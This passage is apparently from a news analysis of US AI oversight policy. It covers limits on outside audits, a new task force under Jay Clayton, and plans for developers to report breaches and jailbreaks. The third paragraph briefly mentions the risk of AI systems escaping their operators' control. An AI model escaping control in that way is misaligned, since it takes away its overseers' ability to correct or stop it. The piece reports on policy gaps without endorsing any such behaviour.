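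Outside audits could be valuable, since an auditor inside a company may see things that CAISSI never does. But Independent en Español notes that companies can limit what outside evaluators see or choose not to use them, and that the administration has not said how it will oversee the accord. In the same article, Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights nonprofit, asked what government testers are for if companies are to set up their own evaluations or hire someone to do them. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave the administration's view in October, saying that "the people at the labs" have to accept responsibility, according to The Straits Times' *US AI task force, led by Jay Clayton*.

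Days after the signing, Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new task force called the Super Intelligence Force. It has until about the beginning of February 2027, 120 days in all, to report on the risks of AI and what the government should do about them. Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar*, citing the Wall Street Journal's account of the charter, says the task force is to review how companies report hacks and other incidents and to recommend improvements "under existing authorities". Officials said the government would still rely mainly on industry to manage risk.

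At its first meeting, in October, the task force agreed to commission a report on cybersecurity, biosecurity and "model control and accountability" from the president's council of science advisers. The plan covered the first two subjects but left out the danger of AI systems escaping their operators' control, which is close to the third. David Sacks, who co-chairs the council, had warned that overzealous testing could delay new models.

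The task force also plans to develop "protocols and mechanisms" for developers to warn the government about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. This could partly replace the reporting duty that lapsed when Biden's order ended. But the White House said the task force had not discussed any new laws or rules, so a developer could presumably withhold a warning that would embarrass it.

The charter allows Trump's officials to extend the task force or hand its functions to an agency. CAISI would be an obvious choice to receive the warnings, since the October practices already encourage developers to send it details of such incidents. However, it would need more staff to investigate them.
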